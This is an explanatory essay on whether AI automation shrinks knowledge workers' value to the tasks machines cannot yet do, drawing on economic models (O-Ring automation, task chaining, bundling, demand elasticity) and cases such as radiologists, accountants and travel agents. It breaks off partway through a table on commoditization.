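# Whether automation reduces a knowledge worker's value to the tasks machines cannot yet do

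## The claim and the argument behind it

Knowledge work is paid work that mainly produces information or judgement, such as a contract, an audit, a piece of software or a diagnosis. Most such jobs mix routine tasks (gathering documents, checking figures, producing a first draft) with tasks that require decisions. Office software has been taking over the routine tasks for decades. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, chatbots built on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text, have also taken on much of the drafting, summarising and coding that older software could not do. People disagree about how this affects the value of the workers who remain. On one common view, they are now worth only what they contribute through the tasks machines cannot do, and those who are no better than their colleagues at these tasks become interchangeable and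 have to compete on price.

### Ninety per cent and ten per cent

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave a much-discussed version of the idea at a press briefing in New York on 5 May 2026. He suggested that when machines take over 90 per cent of a job, everybody moves to the other 10 per cent, which then grows to fill the working day and makes each person about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was recalling recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and drew on two older ideas. The Jevons paradox is the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amdahl's law, from computer science, is that the slowest part of a system limits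 the speed of the whole.

Amodei offered this as good news, but the same arithmetic could also mean less demand for workers. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that lawyers who lose 90 per cent of their work to software might just have less work to do, in which case the country needs fewer lawyers.

The remark also seemed inconsistent with what Amodei had been saying for a year. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Lichtenberg took the May remark as a change of story and wondered whether Amodei had learned something new or had found optimism more convenient. The earlier essays suggest that Amodei's view had changed less than Lichtenberg thought. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he had already written that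 as long as AI is better at only 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent gives people more leverage and higher pay. He also predicted there that AI would eventually become so capable and so cheap that this would stop being true.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei used farming to examine the idea. Ploughs made farmers more productive, then threshing machines and seed drills took over whole tasks, and for a long while farmers did more and more of the shrinking share of the work that was left. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and most people left the land for other work. Amodei "would bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path, because it is advancing faster than farm machinery did and covers so much of human thinking that it will also be good at whatever new jobs appear. If a machine makes widgets but a person must load it, and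 loading takes 1 per cent of the old effort, people can make a hundred times as many widgets. But AI developers close such gaps by collecting examples of whatever the current model does badly and training the next one on them. Amodei adds that AI seems to match lower levels of human ability before higher ones, which could leave people of lower intellectual ability without work, or with very low wages, whatever their profession.

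In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs, and *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Job Risks Are Still Real* quotes him calling present productivity gains "the usual hump". In an essay that month he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Amodei therefore treats the valuable 10 per cent as a stage that workers pass through. Critics such as Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, think AI automates tasks and not professions, which would make the stage permanent. Both views are forecasts, and in the January essay Amodei agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs.

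The idea predates the quarrel. In April 2023 the programmer Kent Beck, known for the software method called Extreme Programming, tried ChatGPT for the first time and announced that 90 per cent of his skills were now worth nothing, while the other 10 per cent had become a thousand times more valuable. *90% of My Skills Are Now Worth $0* explains how he reached that conclusion. In a group exercise he had turned a correct but dull sentence into a punchy one, partly by replacing a weak verb with a stronger one, and he realised that ChatGPT could have done it as well and probably faster. Beck estimated that he had spent 1 to 2 per cent of his life writing, and thought he was pretty good at it for a programmer. That advantage over other people had lost its value, because anyone who thought to ask ChatGPT could now get the same sentence. This is a small example of the interchangeability argument,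 which appears in Beck's post but not in Amodei's remark.

Beck did not know which skills made up the 10 per cent. In a follow-up, *More What, Less How*, he guessed that they were the skills of choosing what to build rather than those of building it. By June 2025, in an interview that Willison (2025) excerpted, he was naming particular skills: having a vision, setting milestones towards it, and keeping a design from growing too complex. Yet at a conference that December he still said that nobody knew which skills would hold their value, and that "even getting to 'it depends' would be progress" (LeadDev, *Nobody knows what programming will look like in two years*, 2026).

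### Three claims in one

Testing this claim requires defining a few terms. A task is one activity, such as checking a contract. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. Automation means that a machine takes over a task from a person; assistance means that the person still does the task, but faster or better with the machine's help. The two are easy to confuse because the same software can automate a task and assist with the job that includes it. Gans gives the example of a manager who hands scheduling to software and spends the saved time on a difficult negotiation. The software has automated scheduling, but it has assisted the manager in the job as a whole.

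The remaining work is the tasks people still do after machines have taken over the others. The remaining-work claim is that a worker's value shrinks to this work, which is small in amount but highly valued. Adding Beck's worry about sameness makes three claims: the remaining work is small, it is highly valued, and only some workers can do it well. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

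The argument assumes that the share of tasks left to people is small, but the figure of 90 per cent is not a measurement in either Amodei's remark or Beck's post. Beck says he was "extrapolating wildly from a couple of experiences". Economists estimate exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A 2024 study by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, reproduced in Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2026), found language models relevant to about 14 per cent of the tasks in an average occupation, and to 30–34 per cent once it counted some of the extra software that firms might build around the models. On that wider count, 18.5 per cent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed. Those estimates are several generations of models old, and the share is surely higher now. But exposure is not a count of tasks that have gone, because it does not separate automation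 from assistance or record whether anyone uses the tool. Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually equate it with job loss. Gans notes that an average also hides how exposure is spread across a job, because the same score can come from a few tasks that AI does completely or from a little help with all of them.

The work left to people can also include tasks that machines can do. The essay *What will remain for people to do* gives several reasons: people may have the comparative advantage in a task even where the machine is better in absolute terms, customers may prefer that a person does it, or it may involve a moral judgement that people want a human to make. Better models would not automatically reduce such work.

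The value of the tasks that remain depends on expertise, the knowledge or skill that a task requires. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) argues that expertise earns a premium only when it is both necessary for the result and scarce. He compares crossing guards with air traffic controllers, who do broadly the same job, since both make quick decisions to stop vehicles from hitting people or each other. In the more recent figures that Autor and Thompson use, the median controller earns $137,380 a year and the median crossing guard $36,370. The guard's work is necessary, and no machine has taken it over, but most adults could learn it quickly. Work that survives automation is therefore not guaranteed to pay well, and much depends on which tasks were automated. If they were the ones that required training, what remains may look more like the crossing guard's job.

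The claim people most often leave unstated is that only some workers can do the remaining work well. In Amodei's version, "everyone" does the 10 per cent, and he doesn't say how well. If the remaining work is small and nearly anybody can do it, the person doing it earns little, even if the product is worthless without it.

### The argument for interchangeability

The step from "machines do most of the job" to "workers compete on price" takes several moves, which Beck's post runs together. Laid out, they are roughly these:

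1. An employer or client pays for a person's contribution about what it would cost to replace that contribution.
2. Once a cheap machine does a task well, anybody can replace a person's contribution to that task for the price of the machine, so skill at the task stops earning a premium.
3. Workers who all have the machine then differ only in the remaining work.
4. Workers who do not differ in the remaining work either are substitutes for one another, and they compete on price.

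The first step is the ordinary economic point that an equally good replacement limits what a worker can charge. If a consultant's advice is worth 10,000 to a client, and another consultant would give equally good advice for 4,000, the first will get about 4,000. This is only approximately true of employees, because finding and training a replacement costs money and many employers can pay less than a worker adds to output (economists call that gap the wage markdown). Formal models of replaceable workers make this point precise, and wage and payroll records provide evidence of how closely actual pay follows it.

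Step 2 depends on the machine doing the task well no matter who operates it. Beck wrote that anyone who knows to ask could get the result, but added that knowing to ask was a hint about the valuable 10 per cent, which leaves room for the result to depend on the operator. Freelance markets are a good place to look for the lost premium, since clients there often buy something close to a single task. Occupations that computers partly automated from 1980 onwards provide a slower test over a much longer period.

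Step 3 looks the weakest. It assumes that people get equally good results from the same tool and that skill in the remaining work does not depend on skill in the routine part. Both assumptions are doubtful. A lawyer who has read a thousand contracts may be better at spotting what a machine's summary of one has left out, so the old skill would still give that lawyer an advantage, though in a different way. Controlled experiments that give the same tool to people of different ability test this step directly.

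Step 4 wrongly equates being the same as one's colleagues with being easy to replace. Two fully qualified air traffic controllers can presumably cover each other's shifts, yet their pay is high because few people qualify. Sameness drives pay down only when plenty of people are the same. Conversely, workers who do differ will still compete on price if the buyer cannot see the difference before hiring. So evidence on how employers judge applicants matters to this step as much as evidence on skill does, and job advertisements and payrolls may show whether firms have begun to treat such workers as replaceable.

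### A report that takes forty hours

Little follows from counting hours, as a made-up case shows. A consultant spends 40 hours on a report and charges 100 an hour, so the client pays 4,000. Collecting data, building tables and drafting take up 36 of those hours. Software now does this routine work for almost nothing, which leaves the consultant four hours of work.

The consultant's four remaining hours are not necessarily worth 400, because 100 an hour was an average over the whole bundle and nobody priced those hours separately. Suppose the 36 automated hours were routine work that the client could always have hired a junior to do at 60 an hour. They were worth 2,160, so the client was paying 1,840 for the other four hours, or 460 for each. Now suppose instead that the automated hours were the skilled ones, and the four left over consist of formatting and delivery, which an assistant would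 do at 30 an hour. Those four hours were worth 120. The hours and the bill are the same in both cases, but the remaining work is worth about fifteen times as much in the first.

The 400 is also the price of only one report, and the consultant now has 36 hours free for other reports. Ten reports a week at 400 bring in 4,000, the same as before. If clients want only three a week at that price, the consultant earns 1,200. The tenfold gain is also an upper limit. Under Amdahl's law, if a machine does a share *p* of the work instantly, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times faster, which is ten times for 90 per cent. If the consultant spends four hours checking the software's output, each report takes eight hours, and a week holds only five.

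The client may value the report as much as ever, but that does not keep the consultant's worth at 4,000. If a dozen other consultants have the software and can do the four hours equally well at 100 an hour, one of them will offer the report for little more than 400. If nobody else is as good, the consultant can charge more. For example, if the best rival would charge 400 for a report that the client considers worth 1,500 less, the client would pay this consultant up to 1,900. That figure depends on the rival's price and on how much better the consultant's four hours are, not on the 36 automated hours. The consultant's yearly earnings also depend on how many more reports clients buy as the price falls, and on whether the four hours are a bottleneck task, meaning one whose quality limits the value of the whole report however good the tables are.

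## When the remaining tasks gain value and when they lose it

Exposure scores cannot show whether the consultant's last four hours of work are a bottleneck. They treat a job as a sum of separate tasks, so automating one task has no effect on the others, and a job with 80 per cent exposure looks 80 per cent affected. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, objects that few jobs work like this, since a cook who gets most of a recipe right has not made most of a meal. Several recent models do link the tasks, but their predictions about the remaining work differ, largely because they assume different links between tasks.

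### Tasks whose qualities multiply

Most of these models descend from Michael Kremer's "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" (1993), named after the type of seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Kremer assumed that making a product takes a series of tasks whose qualities multiply, so one bad task lowers the value of all the others. Quantity cannot make up for poor quality. In *The O-Ring Theory of DevOps*, acolyer (2015) gives the example of a great meal, where two mediocre chefs cannot replace one great one. Multiplying also makes small differences in quality large. Someone who does each of ten tasks at 99 per cent of perfect quality delivers 90 per cent of the product's full value, compared with only 60 per cent for someone who does each at 95 per cent.

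Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a machine to this set-up. A worker has *h* hours to spread over *n* tasks, and each hour on a task adds *a* to its quality. When the tasks are alike, the best plan is to give them equal time, so each has quality *ah*/*n* and output is

(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ

The firm can rent a machine that does any task at a fixed quality θ, at a cost *r* per task. If it automates *k* tasks, the worker spreads the same *h* hours over the *n* − *k* that are left, and output becomes

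θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Automation raises output if θᵏ is greater than (*ah*/*n*)ᵏ × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The last factor is below 1, so output can rise even if the machine is somewhat worse at its tasks than the worker was, because the worker now does the other tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

A made-up example shows how much the gain from automation depends on the machine's quality. Take a job of ten equal tasks, a 40-hour week, and a worker whose quality on each task equals the hours spent on it divided by four. Output is the product of the ten qualities. Working alone, the worker spends four hours on each task at quality 1, so output is 1. If the firm automates nine tasks with a machine of quality 0.9, the worker can spend all 40 hours on the tenth and reach quality 10, so output is 0.9⁹ × 10, or about 3.9. A machine as good as the worker would have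 given the full tenfold gain in Amodei's remark. Being 10 per cent worse on each of the nine tasks removes more than half of that gain. At machine quality 0.7, output falls to about 0.4, so the firm would have done better not to automate. Automation breaks even at a machine quality of about 0.77.

The example also overstates the worker's gain, because few tasks get ten times better with ten times the hours. If quality instead rises with the square root of hours, the tenth task's quality reaches only about 3.2. Output at machine quality 0.9 is then about 1.2, and the break-even machine quality rises to 0.88. For some tasks, quality also has a ceiling. If the tenth task can become at most twice as good, output at the same machine quality drops to 0.77, even though the worker spends all their time on that task.

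The same formulas give output for other numbers of automated tasks:

| Tasks automated (of ten) | Machine quality 0.9 | Machine quality 0.7 | Machine quality 0.9, square-root version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 20.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Output is highest at a middle level of automation. A worker with four tasks left does each of them at 2.5 times the old quality, and handing one more to a machine of quality 0.9 lowers output by more than the extra time for the other three raises it. The sizes of these gains aren't reliable, because the model lets quality rise without limit. But the rise and fall in output matters for the remaining-work claim. The model doesn't guarantee that output is higher at 90 per cent automation than at 60 per cent, and in this example it is much lower.

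Automating several tasks at once can also be worthwhile when automating one or two is not. Suppose the machine, at quality 0.9, costs two units of output per task. After paying for the machine, the firm is left with 0.3 if it automates one task and 0.8 if it automates two, both less than the 1 it started with. Automating five leaves it with 8.9. Such a firm automates nothing for a while and then half the job at once. This illustrates Gans and Goldfarb's finding that firms may need to adopt automation in bundles even if the machines improve smoothly. Imas adds that the incentive to automate grows as a job runs out of human tasks. Spending $10 million to automate one task of twenty still leaves a salary to pay, whereas spending it on the only task left removes the salary. A reader commenting under the essay concluded that white-collar workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly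 stop being valuable.

Under the formula, a worker who is 5 per cent better than a colleague at everything produces 63 per cent more when both do all ten tasks, because the advantage compounds ten times. Once machines do nine of the tasks, the same worker produces only 5 per cent more. All-round competence therefore loses most of its advantage, much as the interchangeability argument has it. But someone twice as good as a colleague at the tenth task still produces twice as much, now on a larger base. The people who gain most are those who were excellent at the remaining task and poor at something the machine has taken over. The two economists who discuss Kremer's model on empiricrafting similarly argue that people are often defined more by their weak links than by their strengths, and that AI may raise the returns of very capable workers by removing the weak links around them.

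In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers graded AI output on tasks from their own jobs. They found that 60 per cent of attempts met the minimum standard without any editing, and just under 50 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's output. These are averages over all the models tested, so the best models did better. Still, if each of nine tasks came out usable 60 per cent of the time and the failures were independent, all nine would come out usable about once in a hundred attempts. Somebody has to check and repair the rest, which uses up some of the hours that automation is supposed to free under the focus mechanism.

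Workers also do not necessarily spend the saved time on the remaining tasks. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports substantial time savings among workers who use AI, but almost no correlation between the time a worker saves and the change in that worker's output. It attributes this to workers deciding for themselves how to use the time, and spending some of it on leisure or on work they find more fulfilling. That may be good for them, but it is not the focus mechanism, or at least not a form of it that shows up in output.

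### How much more clients buy

Even if output per worker does rise, the worker may not be worth more. Autor once argued that productivity improvements in some tasks almost inevitably raise the economic value of the others, citing construction workers, whom cranes and excavators have made far more productive without devaluing them. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* objects by distinguishing average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers, from marginal product, which is what one more worker adds. Employers have reason to pay for the marginal product, and if clients already have nearly all the reports they want, one more analyst adds very little, however many reports each analyst can write.

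So the result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose ten analysts write all the reports that a group of clients buys, and software cuts both the labour in each report and its price to a tenth. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients buy about 3.2 times as many reports, which is enough work for about three analysts. With an elasticity of 1, they buy ten times as many, and all ten analysts keep their jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, there is work for about 32.

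The usual optimistic argument from the Jevons paradox assumes that the price falls as far as the labour does. But analysts' time is rarely the whole cost of a report. If it is half the cost and the rest (data, offices, sales, software) stays the same, a tenfold cut in labour lowers the price only to 55 per cent of what it was. Clients with an elasticity of 1.5 then buy two and a half times as many reports, which is enough work for two or three of the original ten analysts. Keeping all ten busy would take an elasticity of nearly 4. If the firm keeps the saving instead of lowering the price, clients buy no more than before and one analyst is enough.

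The arithmetic also assumes that every report is the same product. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers use the freed hours to improve the product, while in Amodei's remark they mostly use them to make more of it. A better report could attract clients who had never bought one, which would increase demand at any given price. I know of no reason to expect this effect to be equally strong for audits, which many clients buy because the law requires them, and market research, which is optional.

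### Weak and strong bundles

All of this assumes that one person keeps doing whatever the machine doesn't, but the firm could also separate the remaining work from the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models this choice for a job with two tasks. AI can assist with one task while the worker keeps both, or it can do that task alone and leave the worker with the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. If the cost is low, the bundle is weak, the job narrows, and the machine replaces labour once demand is inelastic enough. If the cost is high, the bundle is strong, and the worker uses the machine but still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the client pays.

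In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano names three things that make a bundle of tasks strong. The firm may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need. For example, a routine call about a bug may turn delicate halfway through, when handing it over would cost more than it saves. Doing one task may also make a person better at another, as talking to the patient helps a radiologist read the scan. Or it may be impossible to tell whose work caused a bad result, so clients and regulators want one person to answer for all of it.

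Accountants and bookkeeping clerks work with many of the same figures, but their job prospects differ in a way that fits this account fairly well. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability of automating accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. The United States still has 1.6 million of them, with median pay of $81,680. Official projections show their employment growing by 5 per cent in the decade to 2034, while employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks falls by 6 per cent. An accountant interprets the law for a particular client and signs the audit, while a clerk mostly records transactions, which software can do separately from the rest of the job.

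Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks. Websites took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment in the trade is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com years. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025, as the agents who stayed moved to planning fees and luxury trips. Silicon Continent presents this as automation taking the weak part of the job and leaving the strong part. Some of the rise is probably due to who stayed, since an average goes up when the lowest-paid people leave, and most of the people who were travel agents in 2000 did not benefit from it because they no longer do the work.

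Garicano and his colleagues come closest to the interchangeability argument when they discuss unbundling. If AI takes over one of a job's two tasks, the workers who used to do both crowd into the other, and the extra supply pushes down its price. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports their finding that productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart, and that doing so can lower wages. In a July 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano called unbundling the real threat to workers, more than automation itself, because it leaves "shells of jobs" that many more people can fill.

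### The radiologists

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, are the standard example of a strong bundle. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, predicted that AI would make them obsolete within a decade. According to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists in the United States has since risen by 17 per cent, vacancy rates are near their highest ever, and average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower pay figure for 2025, $520,000, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by more than a third in that time, so inflation accounts for a good part of the increase, but neither pay nor the number of radiologists has collapsed.

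It's less clear that the bundle is the reason. Works in Progress notes that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, but it also gives two explanations unrelated to bundling. The tools often work less well in hospitals than on benchmarks, and regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or pay for models that read scans without a doctor. A rule that requires a human signature protects a job even if its tasks could easily be separated, but only as long as the rule lasts. For reasons like these, *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that the profession is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere.

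Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Willison quotes, suspects that the picture of jobs as bundles of tasks is incomplete. As far as he can tell, no one has identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the radiology workforce is growing. He thinks most people would deny that a list of tasks could capture their own job, and that they find the idea plausible only for jobs they don't know well. If he is right, counting the tasks that machines cannot yet do is a bad way to measure what is left for people.

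Automation can raise pay for some members of a profession while others lose their jobs, as happened to radiologists at the Chinese company iKang. It runs more than 150 clinics that provide health check-ups, mostly for employers, and reads 7 to 8 million medical images a year. Gong, Li and Liu report that when AI began to read every image first, the time a radiologist needed per image fell by about half. The company moved most of the reading from its branches to 16 regional centres and cut the number of radiologists from 400 to 160 without reducing the volume of images. It chose whom to keep partly on ability, error rates, reliability and seniority, and it paid them more. Missed diagnoses and misreadings became rarer, and customer complaints, which had been few, fell by about half.

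The iKang radiologists had a weaker bundle of tasks. They looked at images, and a general physician combined the findings with the patient's other results. Demand was also close to fixed, because employers who buy annual check-ups don't order more chest scans when reading them gets cheaper. By contrast, the radiology staff grew by 55 per cent in a decade at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group whose radiologists do much more than screen healthy employees. The iKang case fits the theory, and it also fits the remaining-work claim, because senior diagnostic judgement gained value while 240 people lost their positions. However, Gong and colleagues rely on the company's own account, and the case has no comparison group.

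Firms can also redraw a job in ways that neither the old bundle of tasks nor the list of automated tasks would suggest. Gans imagines a hospital deciding how to use its radiologists once AI reads the images. It could combine talking to other doctors and supervising the AI model in one broad role, or give these tasks to two specialists. A skill that mattered little in the old job may become central in the new one, so studies that hold job boundaries fixed can misjudge the effect on wages. In Gans (2026), *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, keeping a bundle together can save the top job, such as a partner's, while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task, such as an associate's.

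### The same job, two different workers

*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann, 2026) drops the assumption that people in an occupation are alike. In its model, each task in an occupation has a weight, each worker has a separate skill level for every task, and the logarithm of a worker's wage is the weighted sum of those skills plus a term common to the occupation. When a machine takes over a task, its weight drops to zero and the other weights grow in proportion. In the paper's example, an occupation has task weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and automating the first task raises the other three weights to 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375.

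Two hypothetical workers in that occupation illustrate the effect on pay. Anna's skill score is 1 in the task about to be automated and 0 in the others. Ben scores 0 in that task and 0.25 in each of the others. Before automation, both have a weighted skill of 0.2 and earn the same. Afterwards, Anna's weighted skill is 0 and Ben's is 0.25, so her wage falls by about 18 per cent and his rises by about 5 per cent, not counting any effect on the occupation as a whole. They had the same job title, exposure score and pay beforehand, so none of these could have predicted the difference.

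To quantify this, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, into 38 clusters. They had a language model write time diaries to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each cluster, and inferred people's skills from the jobs and wages of a sample of Americans whom a survey has followed since 1979. Then they asked how wages would change if language models took over a share of each cluster equal to its exposure score.

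Moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average because people can concentrate on what they are best at, but high exposure lowers them because machines take over those tasks. Individual outcomes vary widely, and both the biggest gains and the biggest losses go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who gain are people who did not choose the job for the task that AI does. Many of those who lose stay because the occupations they would most likely switch to rely on the same skills, so wages there fall for them too. People who move into a highly exposed occupation tend to gain because the job suits them better than it would have before AI changed it.

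An earlier version, by Freund and Mann (2025), describes the pattern in office and administrative jobs. Workers who specialise in processing information leave and earn less, while those who are better at dealing with customers and coordinating people stay and earn more. In the 2026 projection for the whole economy, social skills gain value and analytical skills lose it, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners. The fall in the value of analytical skills would hurt many knowledge workers, who have usually relied on them.

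Freund and Mann present these results as projections that depend on an assumption about what AI will do. They tested the model on the past, where it reproduces the growing return to social skills that other economists have measured since the 1980s. But workers in the model never learn, and Anna's score in the remaining tasks stays at 0. A real worker would presumably learn some of those tasks, so the losses may be smaller than estimated.

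### Why machines may take tasks that people do better

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show why the work left to people may not be whatever machines do badly. They describe a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. When AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, a person checks only the last one, and the earlier steps need no human time.

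A data scientist, for example, might define a question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist reads the draft without seeing the results of the other two steps. A longer chain is less likely to work from start to finish. If the person needs time *t* to check the last step, and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected time is *t* divided by the product of the probabilities, because the person repeats the whole chain until it comes out right.

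In one of their examples, a worker takes 25 units of time on the first step, 6 on the second and 8 on the third. AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 per cent of the time. Having AI do the middle step and checking the result would take almost twice as long as doing it by hand. A firm that assigned each step separately would leave the first two to the worker and give AI only the last, for a total of 35.4. But if AI does all three and the work is checked only at the end, each attempt takes 4 units and the average total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The worker loses the middle step despite being better at it, because interrupting the AI to let a person do it would take more time than the AI's failures add.

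The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does well are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24. The exposure score is 50 per cent in both cases. Better AI may therefore change little for a long time, then reorganise the job abruptly once longer chains become worthwhile, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model but for a different reason.

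The evidence is consistent with this, though it is about how people use AI, not about pay. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings with records of what people use Claude for, and found that the steps AI performs come in unbroken runs much more often than they would by chance. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it does the neighbouring steps. Since O*NET does not record the order of tasks, they had a language model supply it, and then repeated the analysis on business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

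The chain model optimistically assumes that the person at the end always notices a failure, and that checking a report takes the same time whether AI also fetched the data or only wrote the text. But someone reading a polished draft may have no way of knowing that it used the wrong table. If so, a careful firm would stop the chain more often than the model implies, and a person with enough knowledge to spot a hidden mistake would be worth more. Otherwise, long chains are likely to lower the value of the remaining work. Demirer and colleagues point out that a firm could end up hiring a single, potentially less skilled worker to verify the AI's work, although they don't predict whether jobs in general will get broader or narrower.

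### Whether the last task stays human

The hopeful results depend on a person continuing to do the task that limits the others. In the ten-task example, a machine that also does the last task at quality 0.9 produces 0.35 with no worker, against 3.9 with one. The firm gains by keeping the worker and would pay at most the difference. If the worker cannot do the last task at better than quality 2, and the machine's quality θ slowly rises on every task, the difference is θ⁹ × (2 − θ). It is 1 when machine quality is 1, climbs to about 40 at 1.8, and falls to zero at 2. This treats every unit of output as worth the same, which the demand arithmetic gives reason to doubt. A worker who tracked only their own value would see it rise until shortly before it disappeared. Gans makes the same point without numbers, that better automation can raise the value of the labour a firm retains even as the firm's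 alternative to that labour improves.

There is little historical evidence that bottlenecks are permanent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) would have had essentially no growth between then and 2023. In their account, the weakest tasks limit output, and growth came from improving those tasks quickly, mostly by automating them. The tasks that held production back were therefore the ones most worth automating.

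The tasks people keep might then be unimportant ones rather than the bottleneck. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports an argument that most jobs will survive because automating them isn't worth the trouble. Such jobs would be safe, but very different from Beck's skills that became a thousand times more valuable. Cost can also protect more demanding work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) compares the cost of training a computer-vision model to the required accuracy with the cost of the labour it would replace. It concludes that partial automation is often cheapest even in the long run, because the final gains in accuracy are disproportionately expensive. That holds as long as those gains stay expensive, and the cost of AI has been falling quickly.

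Another reason for people to keep doing routine tasks is the practice they provide. In *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker better at related ones, so automating the first few tasks in a cluster adds little or nothing to output. Workers go on doing some of them by hand to stay good at the part machines cannot do. This suggests that a firm which automates contract reading may find a few years later that it is short of lawyers with the judgement that comes from reading a thousand contracts.

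### Who keeps the gain

None of these models shows that the worker receives the extra value. Freund and Mann assume it, because firms in their model compete for workers and bid wages up to what each worker adds. Gans and Goldfarb conclude only that labour income can rise. In Garicano and colleagues' model, the worker's share depends on the bundle staying together, which the employer usually decides. An employer that can easily replace workers, or that faces little competition for them, may keep most of the gain.

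Automation may affect wages even when firms don't use it. In the business-cycle model of Leduc and Liu (2019), *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, firms decide in each period whether to fill a vacancy with a person or with equipment. Having the second option weakens workers in wage negotiations, including in periods when no firm uses it. This is a result from a model, not a measurement of anyone's pay.

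## When workers become interchangeable

A worker can be interchangeable with other people or with a machine. Two paralegals are interchangeable if a firm gets the same contract summary from either, and a paralegal is interchangeable with software if the software's summary is as good. Either can be true without the other. Thousands of people could staff a hotel reception desk that no machine can, while a specialist may be the only person who can do something a machine also does. If an employer can easily hire someone else, pay depends on how many such people there are and how hard employers compete for them. If the employer can use a machine instead, the cost of running it limits pay, however rare the human skill is.

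### Work that anyone can do

The first kind of interchangeability worried people long before computers. Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* with a pin factory, where splitting the work into eighteen simple operations made workers vastly more productive. Karl Marx described the same process from the worker's side in 1849, writing that once a job is simple enough, the worker's "labour becomes a labour that anyone can perform", competitors crowd in, and wages fall. Harry Braverman made the related argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that the "scientific management" Frederick Taylor had recommended to factory owners stripped workers of their skills.

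Economists have mostly followed Smith and studied the gain in productivity. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) models both effects together. It defines "commoditization" as technical change that makes output depend less on who does the work. For example, warehouse workers used to have to remember where products were kept, and now follow directions from a handheld device. Customer service agents used to have to understand the products, and now read scripted answers from a screen. Steinsson, who worked at McDonald's in the 1990s, recalls that salting the hamburgers was the only step of preparing a meal that took real skill.

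In the model, the output of a job is

*z*ˢ × *w*¹⁻ˢ

Here *z* is the quality of the firm's technology, *w* is the worker's aptitude for this particular job, and *s* is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. The result of a standardized task depends only on the technology, like coffee from an espresso machine, while the result of any other task depends on the worker, like coffee from a barista. Suppose the firm's technology has quality 2, and two workers have aptitudes of 1 and 2:

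| Share of tasks standardized | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 7% |

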